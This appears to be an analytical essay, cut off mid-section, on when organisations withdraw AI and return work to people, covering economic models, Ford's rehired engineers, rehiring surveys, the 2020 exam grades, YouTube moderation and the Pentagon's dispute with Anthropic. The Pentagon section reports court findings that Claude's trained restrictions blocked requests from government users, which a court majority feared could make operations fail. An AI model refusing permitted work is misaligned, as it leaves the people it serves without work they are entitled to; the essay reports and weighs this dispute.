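Firms in the early stages of AI adoption may also be better off withdrawing it, although the evidence is ambiguous. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compares net profit margins at large US companies from 2016 to 2025. Outside the technology sector, firms in the early stages of adoption had margins 2 to 3 percentage points lower than firms with little or no AI, while firms at the most advanced stage had margins 12.6 points higher. These figures could support either withdrawing AI or adopting more of it. The study notes that the firms that expected to benefit most may have adopted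 AI most aggressively. If so, an ordinary firm that adopts more AI should not expect a 12.6-point gain.

A firm that withdraws AI also keeps what its staff know, a benefit it doesn't share with rivals. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) adds lost capability to Falk and Tsoukalas's model. The harm to demand still falls mostly on other firms, but the firm that automates bears the loss of its own capability. It therefore has a reason to keep some work with people whatever its rivals do. Its managers may not act on that reason, because they may collect the savings this year and leave before the firm needs the skills.

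Withdrawing AI can be profitable if customers value human judgement and can tell which firms provide it. A law firm's clients can restrict its use of AI in their instructions. But people buying car insurance usually don't know how the company will decide a claim, so it has little chance of charging more for human assessors.

### The delegation-verification dilemma

Hila's paper, dated June 2026, moves the problem from firms to individual users, who can check the AI's output before relying on it or accept it unchecked. Hila treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each user does better by accepting the output whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if all of them checked. Suppose two analysts are competing for promotion. If both check, each gets a payoff of 3. If neither checks, each gets 2. If only one checks, that analyst gets 1 and the other gets 4.

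Hila adds a mechanism that makes the trap tighten over time. The value of delegating to AI when $n$ people do it is

$$U(n) = \frac{P(n)}{C} + r\,n$$

where $P$ is the quality of the result, $C$ is the effort it takes, and $r$ measures the benefit of working the way others work. Quality falls once too many people delegate, because unnoticed errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them.

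In this invented example, the value of work is its quality divided by the effort it takes. Delegated work also gains a benefit from fitting in, equal to $rn$, where $n$ is the share of users who delegate and $r$ is 1. Careful work has a quality of 1.0 and takes 0.5 of effort, so it is worth 2.0. Delegated work has a quality of 0.4 and takes 0.25 of effort, so it is worth 1.6 before the benefit of fitting in. When a tenth of users delegate, the total for delegated work is 1.7, and careful work is worth more. When nine tenths delegate, the quality of delegated work has dropped to 0.3, but its total has risen to 2.1, so the careful user switches to delegating. Hila calls the result delegation lock-in.

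In this second mechanism, people benefit from fitting in with their colleagues, so it isn't really a prisoner's dilemma. In the invented case, a user among careful colleagues does best by being careful, so careful work can sustain itself once enough people do it, much as human teams can in Banerjee and Wang's model. In a prisoner's dilemma, each member gains by cheating, so a group that wants to go back needs rules with penalties. If people stay because they benefit from fitting in, persuading enough of them to change at once may work.

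Hila describes two other possible outcomes. In one, a lasting minority of users who care about understanding or accuracy keep checking, which prevents the others from taking over completely. In the other, institutions impose rules on disclosure and sources that make careless delegation less rewarding. Lock-in may also break down on its own if nobody can tell good work from bad and errors pile up. The paper has no data, so it can't show which outcome is likely.

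In Pinter's model, when all firms verify their AI agents' work more thoroughly, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly cancels the improvement. Verification does better in the model when firms fund it by installing slightly less AI.

### Monopolies, public agencies and armed forces

A monopoly bears all of its own demand loss. With $N$ equal to 1, the formula gives 35 per cent, the joint optimum, so a monopolist in this model never automates more than suits it. If it cuts automation below that level, its customers have no rival to move to and leakage is zero, at least until a competitor with AI enters the market. The reversal gap remains, because retraining staff costs a monopolist as much as any other firm. A monopolist is also under less pressure to notice that its AI works badly.

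A public agency that decides tax or benefit claims is in a similar position, except that it has a budget to meet rather than a profit to protect. If a case costs £8 when a person decides it and £1 when AI does, returning 100,000 cases a year to people costs an extra £700,000. The agency has to find the money or let the queue grow, and the finance ministry may object. But claimants cannot take their case to another country's tax office, so no rival gains from the decision. Withdrawing AI unilaterally should therefore be expensive for an agency but almost never self-defeating, unless the agency buys its assessments from contractors who keep using AI. The lack of rivals also means that courts, auditors and voters have to discover the errors.

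Withdrawing AI is hardest for armed forces, because one state's loss is its opponent's gain. When a firm goes back to people, its rivals benefit from the extra spending, but the firm loses only the savings from AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state which removed AI from its military would be weaker than its rivals. Suppose two equal states with automated forces each have an even chance of winning a war, and automation makes a force three times as effective. If only one state returns to human decisions, its chance drops from 50 to 25 per cent. If both return, each has a 50 per cent chance again. Neither the number of rivals nor any saving on wages affects this result.

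Even then, withdrawing alone can sometimes be the better choice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each automated force has a 2 per cent chance a year of starting a war by accident. If both sides are automated and equally likely to win, a state has about a 4 per cent chance each year of being in an accidental war and a 2 per cent chance of losing one. If it withdraws, an accidental war becomes half as likely, but the state would lose three times out of four, so its yearly chance of losing one falls to 1.5 per cent. This advantage disappears if the chance of a deliberate war is more than about 2 per cent a year, because the state would also be more likely to lose that war. Withdrawing might also invite an attack, so the choice depends on how a government weighs the risk of accidents against the risk of a deliberate war.

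## Companies that gave work back to people

A few large companies have returned work to people since 2025, usually because AI was doing it badly. Ford's case is the best documented.

### Ford's 350 engineers

On 24 June 2026 Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters that the company had mistakenly thought it could introduce AI, feed in its design requirements and get a high-quality product, Fox Business reported in *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark*. Over the previous three years Ford had gathered about 350 veteran engineers, whom it calls "gray beards", to correct the mistake.

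Ford had relied on AI in engineering and on the assembly line, where 900 AI cameras inspected cars. CBT News' *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality push falls short* reports that the cameras missed defects that experienced staff caught. Poon attributed this to many veterans leaving before Ford could use their knowledge to train the tools. The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) adds that the tools amplified weak inputs instead of catching design flaws.

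Ordinary cost-cutting probably removed much of the expertise that Ford was missing, and AI then failed to make up for the loss. Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) traces the lost expertise to a 2019 restructuring meant to flatten management. Many headlines, such as Tom's Guide's *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI*, gave the impression that Ford had dismissed these engineers to make room for AI and then hired them back. Ford says it added the specialists "through internal promotions or new talent", as quoted in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*. Some were former employees, and others came from suppliers and rival carmakers.

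Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* that recalls were costing Ford 4.8 billion dollars a year by mid-2024. In 2025 Ford set a record for the most recalls by a carmaker in one year. Carscoops puts the loss from defects around the redesigned Super Duty truck in 2023 at 1 billion dollars. These figures cover all of Ford's quality problems, and much of the cost may have had nothing to do with AI.

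Ford's recall costs explain why hiring the engineers was an easy decision. If each engineer costs Ford an assumed 250,000 dollars a year, all 350 cost about 88 million, so they pay for themselves by cutting a 4.8 billion dollar recall bill by 2 per cent. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, says lower warranty and recall costs are already worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the company.

The engineers took back only part of the work. They run mandatory weekly design reviews to look for likely failures before a design reaches the factory, and they train junior staff. They also reprogram the AI tools, and Rosenholtz suspects they are training their own replacements. Inspection stayed automated. Rogelberg describes a vision system that uses ordinary smartphones to check hose and electrical connections and alerts an operator when it finds a fault. Ford runs it in 33 plants with more than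 1,000 cameras. Ford has also added more than 100,000 AI-powered software tests, so it may well use more AI now than when Poon's tools fell short.

The results look good, but it is hard to say how much the engineers contributed. The market research firm JD Power (2026) ranked Ford highest among mass-market brands for initial quality, for the first time since 2010. Ford (2026) also credits a 2023 reorganisation, closer work with suppliers and the replacement of about two-thirds of the senior leaders in its industrial system. Its biggest improvement was in infotainment, which it attributes to better software. Design reviews by hardware engineers probably contributed little to that improvement.

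JD Power also counts only problems that owners report in the first 90 days. Ford had issued 51 recalls by late June 2026, more than double the number of the next carmaker, and they covered more than 11 million vehicles. Its chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, says recalls lag behind improvements in design. That is plausible, since many of the recalls involve older cars.

Ford could also hire engineers with decades of experience who still worked at suppliers and other carmakers. Firms that give work back to people later may find fewer candidates if their industry has stopped training them.

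### Commonwealth Bank, Klarna and IBM

Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs in 2025, saying an AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Illingworth (2026) recounts in *The Work AI Handed Back* that the bank was in fact offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. It reversed the redundancies the same year and admitted that its assessment had been flawed.

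The bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week should have raised doubts about cutting 45 jobs. If an average call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls are about 333 hours of work, enough for nine full-time staff. To occupy 45 people working 37.5 hours each, the average call would have to last about 50 minutes. The jobs may have involved more than answering calls, but the bank seems to have made a staffing error, however well the bot worked. Restoring the jobs doesn't take any calls away from the bot, and the bank could cut the same jobs again if its call volumes really fell.

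Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had gone much further. Tom's Guide reports a claim that its chatbot did the work of 700 service staff. In May 2025 the company was recruiting human agents again, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on automation. A spokesperson told Hong (2026, *'AI rebounding'*) that complex and sensitive cases needed people and that Klarna had begun hiring a "small number" directly. This implies that the chatbot still handled routine enquiries, which probably make up the majority.

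IBM often appears in the same lists, but the evidence that it took work back from AI is thin. Its internal assistant, AskHR, answers 94 per cent of employees' questions without passing them to a person. In February 2026 the company announced that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States, including for jobs that AI can supposedly do. IBM seems to be hiring more junior staff while leaving AskHR as it is, though Illingworth treats the hiring as a reversal. Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) reports that IBM cut 8,000 workers in 2023 to bring in automation and later rehired some, but it gives no number for the rehires.

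Illingworth thinks all these companies counted what the software produced and overlooked the problems that people had been preventing. That explanation fits Ford well, but it fits Commonwealth Bank less well because the overtime there was visible at once.

Ford and Klarna both kept their AI systems and, as far as is known, only returned some decisions to people, which is the mildest kind of rollback. Commonwealth Bank reversed within the year, while Ford needed three years to gather its engineers. Shu and Wei's model of growing fit would predict this difference in speed, but Ford's problem was also much larger, and two cases are too few to separate the effects of time and size.

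### What the surveys count

Several firms have tried to measure how common such reversals are, but most of them sell products or services that employers reconsidering AI might buy.

| Survey | What the sponsor sells | Who answered | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHL, October 2026 | Talent assessment | 2,036 employed adults in the US and UK | 16 per cent said an employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them back (19.1 per cent in the US) |
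| Robert Half, mid-2026 | Recruitment | US hiring managers whose organisations had cut jobs because of AI | 32 per cent later reinstated the same or similar roles |
| Orgvue, April 2025 | Workforce planning software | Business leaders | 39 per cent had made people redundant because of AI, and 55 per cent of those admitted wrong decisions |
| Gartner, October 2025 | Business research and advice | 321 customer service leaders | 20 per cent had cut staff as they moved to AI |

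An incorrect version of the SHL figure has spread. Hong's headline reports that nearly 20 per cent of US workers replaced by AI were asked back, but the 19.1 per cent is a share of all American respondents, including those whom AI never replaced. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026), the research firm Propeller Insights surveyed 1,029 people in the United States and 1,007 in the United Kingdom online.

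Read correctly, the figure is hard to believe. About 160 million people work in the United States, so 19.1 per cent would be roughly 30 million people whom an employer had replaced with AI and then asked back. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that tracks announced layoffs, counted 121,401 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first ten months of 2026 and 54,836 in 2025. Thirty million is about 170 times those two counts combined. Challenger's counts leave out unannounced cuts and cuts that employers don't attribute to AI, but a gap this large suggests that many respondents understood "replaced" loosely. Some may have meant that AI took over one of their tasks or shifts.

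Robert Half asked employers instead of workers and limited the question to organisations that had cut jobs, so its figure is more plausible. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports a similar result, 29 per cent, from a Robert Half survey of 2,000 hiring managers. But a manager whose company cut 100 jobs and refilled three could give the same answer as one whose company refilled them all. In the mid-year survey, 40 per cent of those who had reinstated roles said the work needed institutional knowledge that AI lacked, and 38 per cent said it needed more human oversight than expected. But 39 per cent cited increased business demand, which could lead a firm to hire even when its AI works well.

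The research firm Forrester predicted in late 2025 that employers would quietly reverse about half of the layoffs they attributed to AI, and that most would move the work to cheaper offshore staff. Gartner expects half of the businesses that cut customer service staff because of AI to refill the jobs under new titles by 2027. If Forrester is right, people will make the decisions again, but often they will be different people, and employers won't recover what their former staff knew.

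Rehiring is also a poor measure of how often firms stop using AI. If Ford had cut the engineers' jobs because of AI, a survey like Robert Half's would count the company as a reversal, even though it now runs more automated tests than before. Measuring how often firms stop would require tracking the same firms' use of AI for several years, which a national statistics office could do better than a recruiter.

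Rehiring surveys also miss firms that delegated decisions to AI without dismissing anyone, and these are the great majority. Bonney and colleagues found that only 2 per cent of US firms using AI had reduced employment. If a third of those later rehired, the rehiring figures would include fewer than 1 per cent of firms using AI. The rest may have taken decisions back or left them with AI, and the number of rehired staff would be the same either way.

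The ratchet claim is about firms that want something back and haven't taken it. The Orgvue and Robert Half results together give a rough estimate of how common these firms are. If 55 per cent of the firms that cut jobs regret some of the cuts, and 32 per cent refilled some of the jobs, then at least 23 per cent regret the cuts and have refilled none, which is about two in five of the firms with regrets. The estimate could be far off, because the two surveys asked different people in different years, and a firm can regret whom it dismissed without regretting the automation.

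### What returning workers ask for

SHL also asked what workers would want before going back. Among those whose employer had asked them to return, 51 per cent wanted a substantial pay rise, 42 per cent wanted written guarantees of job security, and 40 per cent wanted openness about how the employer would use AI in their role. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) reports that 8 per cent would not return on any terms. This group has only about 330 people, and the doubts about who counted as replaced apply here too. The answers are also opening demands, and employers may have agreed to smaller rises.

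Even so, they show that giving work back to people can mean higher pay every year, on top of a single payment for hiring and retraining. In the earlier example, a firm returns a job to people only when AI costs over £3,000 a year more than they would. If a worker who used to earn £40,000 now wants 15 per cent more, people cost an extra £6,000 a year. The firm then goes back only when AI costs over £9,000 a year more than the old wage, and the reversal gap grows from £5,000 to £11,000.

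A written job guarantee discourages a firm that is unsure about bringing staff back, because the firm must pay them for the full term even if a better model appears. Once signed, though, the guarantee formally entrenches the work returned to people, since automating the job again won't save the wage until the guarantee runs out.

Refusals to return matter most when a firm needs a whole team back. If each former employee has an 8 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, there is about a 43 per cent chance that all ten members of a team will be willing to return. The firm can replace those who refuse, but it may not be able to replace the team's knowledge of how to work together.

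### When the AI's mistakes make money

Ford, Commonwealth Bank and Klarna all reversed course because AI, or their plans for it, had worked out badly for them, and they bore much of the cost themselves. Ford paid for the recalls, the bank had to offer overtime, and Klarna risked losing customers. The known cases also favor companies willing to publicize their reversals. Ford told its story in the week it topped the quality ranking, while a firm that regrets its AI but can't afford to give it up has little reason to tell anyone. The cases are good evidence that firms can take back work when AI does it badly and the firm bears the cost. They provide very little evidence about AI that is profitable for the firm and harmful to other people.

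A hypothetical insurer handles 100,000 claims a year, and AI saves it £7 on each, or £700,000 in total. The AI refuses 1,000 valid claims of £1,000 each that human assessors would have paid. If none of those customers appeals, the insurer keeps another £1 million, so the errors more than double its gain from using AI.

Suppose each successful appeal costs the insurer the £1,000 claim plus £500 in handling. Two-thirds of the wrongly refused customers would have to appeal and win before the errors cost the insurer more than they saved it. Even if all 1,000 won, the errors would cost it a net £500,000, less than the £700,000 it saves. The insurer has no financial reason to return the claims to people, and it would never appear in a list of firms that regretted AI. Its reputation might suffer, but only if customers could tell a wrongful refusal from a correct one.

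Ford was in a different position partly because carmakers in the United States must repair safety defects free of charge, so they bear much of the cost of their bad designs. The insurer would need a similar obligation. If nobody appealed, a penalty of more than £1,700 for each wrongful refusal would outweigh both the withheld claims and the saving on processing. If the regulator found only half of the wrongful refusals, the penalty would have to be twice as large.

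## Automated decisions withdrawn by public bodies and platforms

The hypothetical insurer can keep a harmful claims model because most of the customers it wrongs never find out. But with public bodies and online platforms, thousands of people sometimes learn at about the same time that an automated decision has gone against them. Two cases from the Covid-19 pandemic show how quickly humans can then take over such decisions again. The Pentagon's removal of one company's AI in 2026 took longer than either, even though other AI models took over the work.

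### England's exam grades

In March 2020 the British government closed England's schools and cancelled the summer's exams, including A-levels, which 18-year-olds take and universities use to choose students. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked every school for the grade its teachers expected each pupil to get and for a ranking of the pupils in each subject. Teachers' predictions tend to be generous, so Ofqual used a statistical model to keep national results close to those of earlier years. The model was a fixed formula and used no machine learning.

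The formula relied mainly on each school's past results. In a given subject, the share of a school's pupils who would get grade $k$ was

$$P_k = C_k + r\,(q_k - p_k)$$

Here $C_k$ is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in recent years, $q_k$ is the predicted share for this year's pupils, based on exams they took when they were younger, and $p_k$ is the same prediction for the pupils from those recent years. The factor $r$ is the proportion of this year's pupils for whom Ofqual had results from those younger exams.

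Suppose 10 per cent of a school's past chemistry pupils got an A, and the predicted share of A grades is 14 per cent for this year's class and 12 per cent for the earlier ones. With $r$ at 0.9, the formula gives an A to 11.8 per cent of this year's class, or about three pupils out of 25. The top three in the teachers' ranking get an A, and the fourth gets a B even if the teachers were certain that pupil would get an A. At a school where nobody had recently got the top grade, an outstanding pupil had little chance of getting it.

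Ofqual relied on teachers' grades in very small classes and gave them some weight in classes of up to about 15. Private schools teach more classes of that size, which helps explain why their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points in comprehensive schools.

Pupils received their results on 13 August. The model had lowered 39 per cent of the teachers' grades, about 280,000, and raised 2 per cent. Many pupils lost a university place that morning. Scotland had used a similar method and abandoned it on 11 August, a week after its own results. In England, pupils protested outside the Department for Education, lawyers prepared challenges, and some of the government's own MPs demanded a change. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, at first defended the grades. On 17 August he and Ofqual announced that every pupil would get the teachers' grade, or the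 model's grade if that was higher.

The reversal took four days, largely because schools had sent Ofqual their teachers' grades weeks before, and these could replace the model's. Ofqual had run the model only once, so nobody had reorganised any work around it. Pupils could also see how much the model had lowered their results, since their schools could tell them the grades their teachers had given. University places were about to run out, so every day of delay hurt a minister whom everyone held responsible.

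Exams and the old grading standard did not return as soon as the model was dropped. The share of A-level grades in England that were A or A* rose from 25.2 per cent in 2019 to 38.1 per cent under the teachers' grades in 2020. More pupils therefore qualified for their university places than universities had planned for, and the government lifted its cap on student numbers. Teachers set the grades again in 2021. Exams returned in 2022, and Ofqual brought grading back to roughly the old standard in 2023, three years after it abandoned the model.

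### YouTube's reviewers

On 16 March 2020 YouTube announced that it was sending many staff home, including video reviewers. Until then, software had found most of the videos that broke the rules, and a person had usually checked them before removal. For the time being, the company would let the software remove more videos without that check.

YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June, up from 6.1 million in the previous three months. It had chosen to remove too much rather than too little, and it accepted lower accuracy in areas such as child safety and violent extremism, where removals more than tripled as a result. To limit the harm to the videos' creators, it mostly stopped issuing the formal warnings that can lead to a channel's closure.

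Appeals rose from about 166,000 to 325,000 over the same two periods. YouTube granted about half of them, up from a quarter, and restored some 160,000 videos. Fewer than 3 per cent of removals led to an appeal, so the appeals are weak evidence of how many of the other 11 million videos the software wrongly removed. Creators complained, and civil society groups asked the platforms to keep records of what their software had removed so that researchers could look for mistakes later.

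In September Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the company was giving more decisions back to human reviewers. Removals fell to 7.9 million videos between July and September. The return was only partial, because people resumed checking videos before removal but software still found the great majority of them. It is unclear how much the software's mistakes prompted the change, because reviewers were also becoming available again. YouTube had called the arrangement temporary from the start and had kept its reviewers, so it avoided almost all the rehiring and retraining costs that deter other organisations from reversing automation.

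By 2025 the large platforms differed in how they divided moderation between people and automation. TikTok removed about 211 million videos in the first three months of that year, 184 million of them (87 per cent) by automation, and later restored 7.5 million. In August it put hundreds of British moderation jobs at risk as it moved work to other offices and relied more on AI.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, limited its automated removals in January 2025, saying that one or two of every ten removals on a typical day might have been mistakes. Its software would now look mainly for illegal and severe material, such as terrorism and fraud. For lesser breaches, the company would wait until a user reported a post. Most of the decisions it withdrew from software are therefore no longer made, because Meta does not review these posts unless someone reports them. An organisation that is willing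 to leave a decision unmade can stop automating it without giving it back to people, but an insurer could not do this with claims.

Since February 2024, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required platforms to handle appeals under the supervision of qualified staff, and not by automated means alone. This is a small example of a law entrenching human decisions. It covers few cases, judging by how rarely YouTube's users appealed.

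### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon hired Google, OpenAI and xAI alongside Anthropic, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. Anthropic's agreement was worth up to 200 million dollars over two years. But Fortune (2026) reports that until early 2026 Claude was the only AI model authorised in classified settings.

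In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it preferred.

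A senior Pentagon official said that it was unclear what the two restrictions covered, and that the military could not negotiate individual uses with a company or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth saw the restrictions as a private company's veto over military operations. On 24 February 2026 he told Anthropic to accept the new terms by 27 February, or the Pentagon would declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

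Anthropic refused. On 27 February Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology at once, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department's components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days, or by about 1 September.

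Several civilian agencies were much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems by the end of the following week. The court record doesn't show how much these agencies depended on Claude, but the government's lawyers described the removals as routine management of "optional AI models".

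### Two rulings on the same dispute

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had acted under two procurement laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her within weeks. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war. The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude.

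Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, went mostly in Anthropic's favour. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public and had denied it a fair hearing. She also found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a model once the military had installed it. The installed copy doesn't change, Anthropic cannot access it or switch it off, and the two disputed restrictions were contract terms that the company had no technical means of enforcing. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust the company.

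A month later, on 25 September, the appeals court ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon. The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic also trains restrictions into Claude itself, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. The majority saw no retaliation because it believed the Pentagon had acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not on the company's opinions about regulating AI. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

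The two courts gave different weight to some of the same events. The government had cited Claude's refusal of requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the military operation. The law before Lin concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the one before the appeals court covers sabotage by "any person", which may have made the Pentagon's case easier there.

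On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would threaten every defence contractor (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

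The litigation was over the label, which also barred other defence contractors from using Claude in their military work. The Pentagon's right to stop using Claude was not in dispute. Lin wrote that it was free to choose whichever AI supplier it liked, and her order left agencies free to end their contracts lawfully. The case for easy reversal assumes that an AI supplier has little legal protection against a customer leaving. That was true here, and the delay had other causes.

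### Seven months to change supplier

Before the break, the official who spoke to Axios had said the Pentagon would need an "orderly replacement". The US military used Claude in its attack on Iran and kept using it after Trump's order, according to two sources cited in CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to another model, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

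The Pentagon already had contracts with three possible replacements, but it still had to approve them for sensitive work and build them into its systems. Lin's ruling describes how cloud companies and the Pentagon test the security and behaviour of each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Even an OpenAI product for unclassified work needed months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it at the end of August (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026).

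On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, estimated that "about 90%" of the move was complete and said the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He did not say what the 90 per cent measured, and he had an interest in describing a smooth transition because he had written the memo that justified the designation.

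Accounts of when the Maven Smart System stopped using Claude are hard to reconcile. Maven, a platform run by the software company Palantir, sorts and analyses intelligence for the military and was one of the most important systems to use Claude. Michael said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", but gave no date. If the Pentagon was still only testing replacements on 8 June, the switch probably came that summer, unless Maven moved ahead of the other classified systems. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a later account of the BBC's reporting, mentions Maven as a system that carried Claude and attributes the late finish to Claude's presence in several systems, but it gives no date for Maven either.

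According to the same account, the BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The report came 214 days after the removal order, about five weeks past the deadline.

The work stayed with AI throughout. On 31 August xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for unclassified work (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster. One official told Vincent that staff had to run work through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office. Another, who pays for Claude at home, said it did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, largely because the portal did not allow AI agents or access to an inbox.

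This was purely a change of supplier, not a rollback as defined at the start, because no decision moved from software to an officer, as far as the public record shows. If anything, the Pentagon was trying to widen what it could use AI for. It objected to Anthropic's limits on two uses and replaced it with companies that Hegseth said had never raised such concerns. Park's point about stacked delegation applies here, since Anthropic had held some of the authority through its limits and the Pentagon took that authority back by changing suppliers.

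The government's break with Anthropic was also incomplete. Anthropic announced a more capable model, Mythos, in April, and Lin's ruling cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, soon began using it.

This case gives some support to the argument by Hendrycks and colleagues that armed forces will find it very hard to give up AI. For seven months during a war, the Pentagon kept using a supplier it had publicly called a danger to national security, and there is no sign that it considered doing without AI in the meantime. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the Pentagon wanted AI, so it never found out how hard it would be to return the work to analysts, and because a six-month phase-out is a normal precaution with any large system.

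Michael concluded from the episode that it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model", and he wanted several. That could make a real rollback, in which people take the work back, less likely. An organisation with several approved models is safer because it can drop any of them quickly. But it no longer has to fall back on people when one supplier fails, so its staff get even less practice at the work.

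### What made reversal fast or slow

| Case | Time to reverse | What took over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| England's exam grades, 2020 | 4 days after the results | Teachers' grades, already collected |
| YouTube's automated removals, 2020 | About 6 months, and only in part | Reviewers who were still on the payroll |
| The Pentagon's use of Claude, 2026 | About 7 months after the removal order | AI models from OpenAI, Google and xAI |

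Whether a substitute was ready seems to explain most of the difference in speed. Ofqual already had substitute grades on file and could use them at once, while YouTube had to wait until its reviewers could work again. The Pentagon had signed contracts with substitute suppliers more than seven months before its break with Anthropic, but the switch still took about seven months after the break, because a contract is only the first step in putting a model to work on a classified network. Organisations that want to be able to go back to human assessors may face the same delay if they only keep a list of former assessors who might return. They may be able to switch faster if they keep some assessors deciding claims every week.

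In all three cases one body could order the change and did. A minister and a regulator withdrew the exam model, YouTube's managers changed their own rules, and Hegseth's department could instruct every unit that used Claude. These cases therefore can't show what happens when nobody has that authority, as in an industry where thousands of firms have each handed a few decisions to AI.

Visible victims mattered most in the exam case. YouTube's creators could see that a video had been removed, but most never appealed, and the company could restore a video quietly. The Pentagon's decision came from a dispute between a buyer and a seller and involved no victims. If a model helped choose a wrong target, the people harmed would be unlikely to learn of its role and would have no way to appeal.

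An Australian scheme, later known as Robodebt, shows that these conditions are not always enough. From 2016 the welfare agency automatically averaged people's yearly income from tax records, compared it with what they had reported each fortnight, and demanded repayment of benefits. This too was simple arithmetic, not AI. One government ran the scheme, newspapers carried victims' accounts from early 2017, and staff could have returned to checking payslips. The government kept the averaging until November 2019, shortly before it conceded in court that such a debt was unlawful. In 2020 it agreed to repay about 721 million Australian dollars.

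The Australian government had counted on its debt scheme to recover more than a billion dollars, so dropping it would have left a gap in the budget. Ofqual's grading model saved nobody any money. English pupils also got their results on the same day and could compare them with their teachers' grades, while Australian claimants got separate letters over several years, and many believed they owed the debt.

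## Whether rivals can withdraw AI together

A firm that cannot afford to withdraw AI alone needs its rivals to withdraw it too, either by agreement or because the law requires it.

In this respect, a legislature can end an emergency power more easily. The vote may be hard to win, but if it passes, the power ends everywhere the statute applied, and no rival government inside the country keeps using it.

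A rule that ends AI delegation across an industry has to apply to every competitor, and some may be abroad. How much this matters depends on the service. A car insurer usually needs a licence in the country where it sells policies, so a national rule can cover foreign insurers too. A translation agency needs no licence, and its customers can buy from a country that has no rule. If 30 per cent of sales went to foreign agencies as automated as the domestic ones used to be, the rule would lose 30 per cent of its effect.

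### Whether firms can keep a promise to automate less

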